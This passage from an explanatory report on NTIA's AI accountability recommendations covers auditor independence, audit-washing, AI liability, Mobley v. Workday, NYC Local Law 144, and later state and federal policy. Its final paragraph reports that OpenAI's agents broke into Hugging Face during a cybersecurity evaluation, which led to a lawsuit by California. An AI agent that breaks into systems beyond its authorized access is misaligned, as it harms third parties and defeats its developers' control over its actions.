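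Some commenters feared that auditors would serve the interests of the companies that hire them. Goodman wants professional standards of independence, as in financial auditing, and cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which takes account of other services an auditor has sold to the same company in the previous 12 months. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, wanted auditors to be liable for false assurance. But strict rules reduce the number of people who can do the work. The Mozilla Foundation told the European Commission in 2023 that few organisations were ready to audit large platforms and that many likely candidates had ties to the industry. Anthropic told NTIA that red-teaming talent was concentrated inside private AI labs. Goodman acknowledges the tension between strict standards and the supply of auditors, and hopes that federal support for training, test data and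 computing power will produce more of them. Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, said it would take "years" to build a strong auditing mechanism, according to Communications Daily (2024).

In the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that the average developer satisfied well under half of the indicators, which suggests that outsiders still start with limited information. An auditor with a contract can ask for more, but the contract may restrict what the public learns. Goodman raises this problem in the case of red-teamers who have to sign nondisclosure agreements.

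A weak audit can also be worse than none if it gives a bad system a good reputation. Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" for this in 2023. An auditor of the invented hiring tool could rerun the vendor's test on the vendor's own sample and confirm the 0.92 without examining any employer's use of the tool. Goodman's main safeguard is again to disclose the audit's scope and method. Another expert could then notice the gap, though a rejected applicant probably wouldn't.

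Licensing might also protect established companies from competition. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, warned of a "regulatory moat", while OpenAI supported licences for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. OpenAI may have sincerely worried about such models, but it could also afford a licence more easily than a new competitor. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) recommends balancing the benefits of advance proof against ease of market entry, but does not specify how to weigh them. Risk tiers would exempt many start-ups, but not a small vendor of hiring tools, whose product would count as high-risk because of how employers use it.

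## Attaching consequences: liability, regulation and the market

Section 4 of NTIA's report covers how courts, regulators and buyers use information and evaluations. Goodman explains how better information and evaluations would help each group use its existing powers, and she proposes no new penalties. In the part on courts, NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), she sets aside the design of AI liability as "largely beyond the scope of this Report".

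### Evidence for both sides of a lawsuit

Many existing laws apply to AI. Four federal agencies had said so in a joint statement, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had enforced such laws. It sued the sellers of phone apps that supposedly detected melanoma from photographs of moles, and in other cases it required companies to destroy algorithms they had developed with unlawfully obtained data.

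People can make little use of a law if they don't know that someone has broken it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that a plaintiff may not know whether an AI system played any part in a decision, let alone what data went into it. Such a plaintiff may be unable to establish even a prima facie case, the minimum needed to require a defendant to answer. Accountability inputs could each supply some of the missing information. A rejected applicant would learn from a notice that the employer used a hiring tool, an audit might show that the tool passed one group less often than another, and the vendor's documentation might help explain why.

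The same documents can help defendants. The law firm DLA Piper told NTIA that accountability measures reduce a company's potential liability by showing that it was diligent. The Association for Intelligent Information Management, a trade association, said that AI that helps insurers decide who was at fault in a crash had existed for years, but companies were afraid to use it in case someone contested a decision. The Future Society, however, warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit mainly to escape liability.

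The liability rule determines how much a vendor's record of care matters. Under fault-based liability, the claimant has to show that the vendor was careless, and the vendor's own tests are evidence for or against that claim. Under strict liability, the vendor pays even if it took every precaution, so its records matter mainly for showing whether the tool caused the harm.

A fault-based rule can also discourage testing. If a vendor finds bias and sells the tool anyway, its test results become the claimant's best evidence, and a vendor can avoid creating that evidence by not testing. A court could treat the failure to test as careless, but the claimant would first have to show that a careful vendor would have tested. Mandatory evaluations would remove much of this problem, which is a better argument for them than Goodman's general point that inputs make cases easier to bring.

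### Who should be liable

NTIA lists several questions for others to settle:

- Should liability be strict or fault-based, and how should it interact with rules that apply before any harm occurs?
- How should developers, deployers and others share it?
- Should auditors answer for faulty audits, and if so, only to their clients or to the public as well?
- Are existing laws sufficient?
- Who, if anyone, should have a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability on certain conditions?

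Anthropic wrote that holding model developers "solely responsible for all potential harms" could hinder progress in AI. Salesforce, which sells business software, argued that its customers adapt its general tools, decide how to use them and know what the people affected have been told. Both companies were arguing for rules that would limit their own exposure. Salesforce's argument is good where the harm comes from the customer's choices, but much weaker where the tool was defective when the customer bought it. Anthropic's position is compatible with a developer bearing a large share of the responsibility. Even the Campaign for AI Safety, which wanted tough legislation modelled on the "polluter pays" principle, asked for joint responsibility among AI labs, providers and the organisations that use AI.

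Several commenters wanted liability to follow the ability to prevent harm. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle hard cases in which more than one party could have prevented the harm. In the earlier invented example, a hiring tool favoured applicants with a professional licence, which fewer people in one group held. The vendor could retrain the tool, and the employer could find out whether the job needed the licence, so each could argue that the other was better placed to prevent the harm.

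Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, urged Congress to resist efforts to exempt those who develop, deploy and use AI from liability for the harms they cause. He also worried that a company might avoid laws requiring proof of intent if it left the decision to software. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in effect since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

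Few commenters discussed safe harbours. Durbin and Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, opposed shielding AI companies, while some others wanted protection for researchers, and perhaps some auditors, who evaluate systems in good faith. These positions are compatible, because a researcher who tests a hiring tool doesn't use it to reject applicants. The Future Society opposed shifting all liability to auditors, who can't be expected to find every novel risk, and proposed that developers, deployers and auditors share it.

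### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in California is now deciding whether a vendor is liable for a hiring tool that employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was turned down for all of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that the federal discrimination laws at issue did not cover it as a software vendor.

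Judge Rita Lin rejected that defence in July 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She found that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it found workers for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and an agent can be liable when an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated this function to Workday. He said that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which is more than applying an employer's criteria by rote. He also said that one rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

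Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would succeed only if the employer knew. Lin concluded that without agency liability, it appeared nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She also thought it irrelevant that software did the screening, because liability depends on the function an employer delegates, not on how the agent performs it.

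The ruling established that a vendor can be liable but did not decide whether Workday is, because at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims but let the disparate-impact claims continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) said Mobley had met a "low bar". Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree, although the California district court took the opposite view in 2017.

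Lin ruled mostly against Workday again in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software picks up "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment history. Workday says that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously. Even if that is true, it may not be a complete answer, because a disparate-impact claim can succeed against a criterion that never mentions a protected trait.

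The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue together. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer enables and configures them, and that no evidence shows that its AI scored the members of the collective. Mills gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date.

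If Workday wins, the applicants will have to bring their age claims one by one, and few people can afford to do that over a single rejection. Workday and its customers are also far better placed than an applicant to know whether the tool scored that person. A duty to log each use of a hiring tool and tell the applicant would make that question much easier to settle. There have been few such suits. According to Claims Journal, experts have said this could be because many applicants don't know when an employer uses AI and because suing over new technology is complicated.

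### Regulators and buyers

Regulators can use the inputs to find and prove violations. If a vendor advertised a selection-rate ratio of 0.92 and an audit of comparable applicants found 0.60, the FTC would have grounds to investigate the claim as deceptive. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) makes only the general point that more information and better evaluations will make the work of all kinds of regulators easier.

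That is probably true, but regulators also need powers and staff. Goodman cites Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who found that many agencies can't require companies to keep data, code and documentation, can't subpoena them, lack the skill to audit a system, or lack authority to make rules about its use. An agency with all four problems could do little about a damning audit. In Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, named agencies that could build audits into their existing work, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

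Goodman's main idea for buyers is certification, modelled on ENERGY STAR, a voluntary federal label for energy-efficient products, and LEED, a private rating for green buildings. Either the government or a private body could grade AI systems, and a certificate might give its holder a legal safe harbour. Goodman concedes that a new certifier would struggle to gain credibility, and wants it to publish its standards and methods. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, had complained that NTIA's consultation ignored the market, where companies already offered audits and certificates to win customers.

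The comparison with ENERGY STAR has a weakness that Goodman doesn't discuss. The person who buys an efficient refrigerator also gets the lower electricity bill, and a typical household that chooses labelled products can save about $450 a year on energy. An employer who buys a fair hiring tool gets much less of the benefit, most of which goes to applicants who had no say in the purchase. Employers may still care about fairness, and a biased tool can lead them to miss good staff. But they would pay for a certificate in large part because they fear lawsuits or regulators, so market pressure depends partly on liability and regulation.

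### The eight recommendations

NTIA sorts its recommendations to the federal government into three groups.

| Group | Recommendation | What the government would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance | 1. Audits and auditors | Write guidelines on what audits cover and how to certify auditors |
| | 2. Disclosure and access | Improve standard disclosures, such as model cards and "nutrition labels" |
| | 3. Liability | Convene lawyers, affected communities and others to advise on applying existing rules and, where needed, adding to them |
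| Support | 4. People and tools | Pay for test data, computing power, red-teaming and expert staff |
| | 5. Research | Fund work on evaluation methods, watermarks and safe access for researchers |
| Regulatory requirements | 6. Independent evaluations | Require them, as needed, for high-risk models and systems |
| | 7. Capacity across sectors | Keep registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits, and coordinate agencies |
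| | 8. Contracting | Require suppliers and grantees to manage their AI soundly |

Most of these measures produce or improve inputs. The third is the only one about liability, and it calls for advice. The eighth includes a consequence, because a company that won't comply can lose government business. It would also need fewer new procedures than the others, since agencies already write conditions into their contracts.

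NTIA's publicity made the sixth recommendation sound firmer than it is. In *Building an Ecosystem for AI Accountability*, a speech at Yale Law School on the day of publication, Davidson (2024) said the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest-risk AI systems". An NTIA fact sheet (2024) contained a similar line. In the report itself, Goodman recommends mandatory evaluation "in some circumstances" and warns that audits of all high-risk systems may not yet be feasible. She would delay some requirements if necessary, but expects imposing them to help the audit profession mature. Davidson also wanted technology companies to be liable if they fail to honour their terms of service, according to Communications Daily's *NTIA's Davidson Seeks Federal Audits of 'High-Risk' AI Systems* (2024).

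Industry lawyers read the report as a sign of regulation to come. Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation* told clients that it had no immediate or direct effect on the private sector but gave agencies a "roadmap", and that audit duties deserved particular attention. The Center for Data Innovation, in ITIF's statement, objected to the regulatory approach as a whole. Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a nonprofit research group, warned in Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024) that "technical solutions alone will not produce accountability", and wanted social science methods, public involvement and regulatory action as well. She thought the recommendations could influence how agencies carried out President Biden's executive order on AI, and hoped NTIA would use the report to stress that companies need to be open and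 accountable to succeed in the long term.

### New York City's Local Law 144

By then, New York City had tried a small version of the chain. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and sex bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties are up to $1,500 per violation and accrue daily, according to Mills.

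In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, much as an applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had visibly published an audit.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law, has concluded that its tool is exempt, or uses no tool. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply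 to it, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may also explain why nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths rule of thumb.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received two. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and those who did know might not have got through.

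Local Law 144 supports Goodman's claim that inputs need consequences, though it is an imperfect test. Its penalties are for failing to audit, publish or notify. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has complied, and it faces a consequence only if someone sues or investigates under another law. The studies also have no comparison city with the same law and vigorous enforcement, so they can't show how many more audits enforcement would have produced. They offer a clearer lesson about scope, which is that larger fines alone may achieve little if a company can privately decide that a duty doesn't apply to it. If every large employer had to state whether it uses such a tool, and why it considers the tool exempt, failing to do so would at least be a violation.

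### After the report

NTIA had expected to build on the federal programme under Biden's Executive Order 14110, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Goodman had described her recommendations as a natural follow-on to the order and had counted on the testing work it assigned to NIST. But in April 2025 the White House budget office issued new guidance that still told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to put AI terms in their contracts, which is close to the eighth recommendation.

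The EU dropped a proposed law that would have connected inputs to liability more directly than anything NTIA proposed. Under the draft AI Liability Directive of 2022, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft because it did not expect agreement on it. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes producers strictly liable for defective software and contains similar rules on evidence. It covers injury, property damage and loss of data, so it would not help a rejected job applicant.

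Meanwhile, American states passed laws regulating the developers of the most capable models. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. Both laws resemble NTIA's proposals on disclosure and incident reporting, but they also set penalties, which NTIA left to others. As signed, neither law required an independent audit.

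Outside auditors returned to federal policy in September 2026, when AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. This order is a little awkward because the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards, although an auditor can start preparing without them.

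The accord resembles NTIA's first and sixth recommendations, but this is not evidence that NTIA influenced it, since many people had called for outside audits before and after 2024. The accord is also voluntary, whereas Goodman thought it important to make some measures compulsory, in proportion to risk. A company that breaks a voluntary promise might lose the administration's goodwill, and a regulator might treat the promise as a deceptive claim, but neither is certain.

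On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, the case doesn't raise the question in Mobley of whether a vendor is liable for its customers' use of a tool. The allegation bears on the standard of care, which NTIA also left to the courts. If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to decide what precautions a careful developer takes when it tests a dangerous system.
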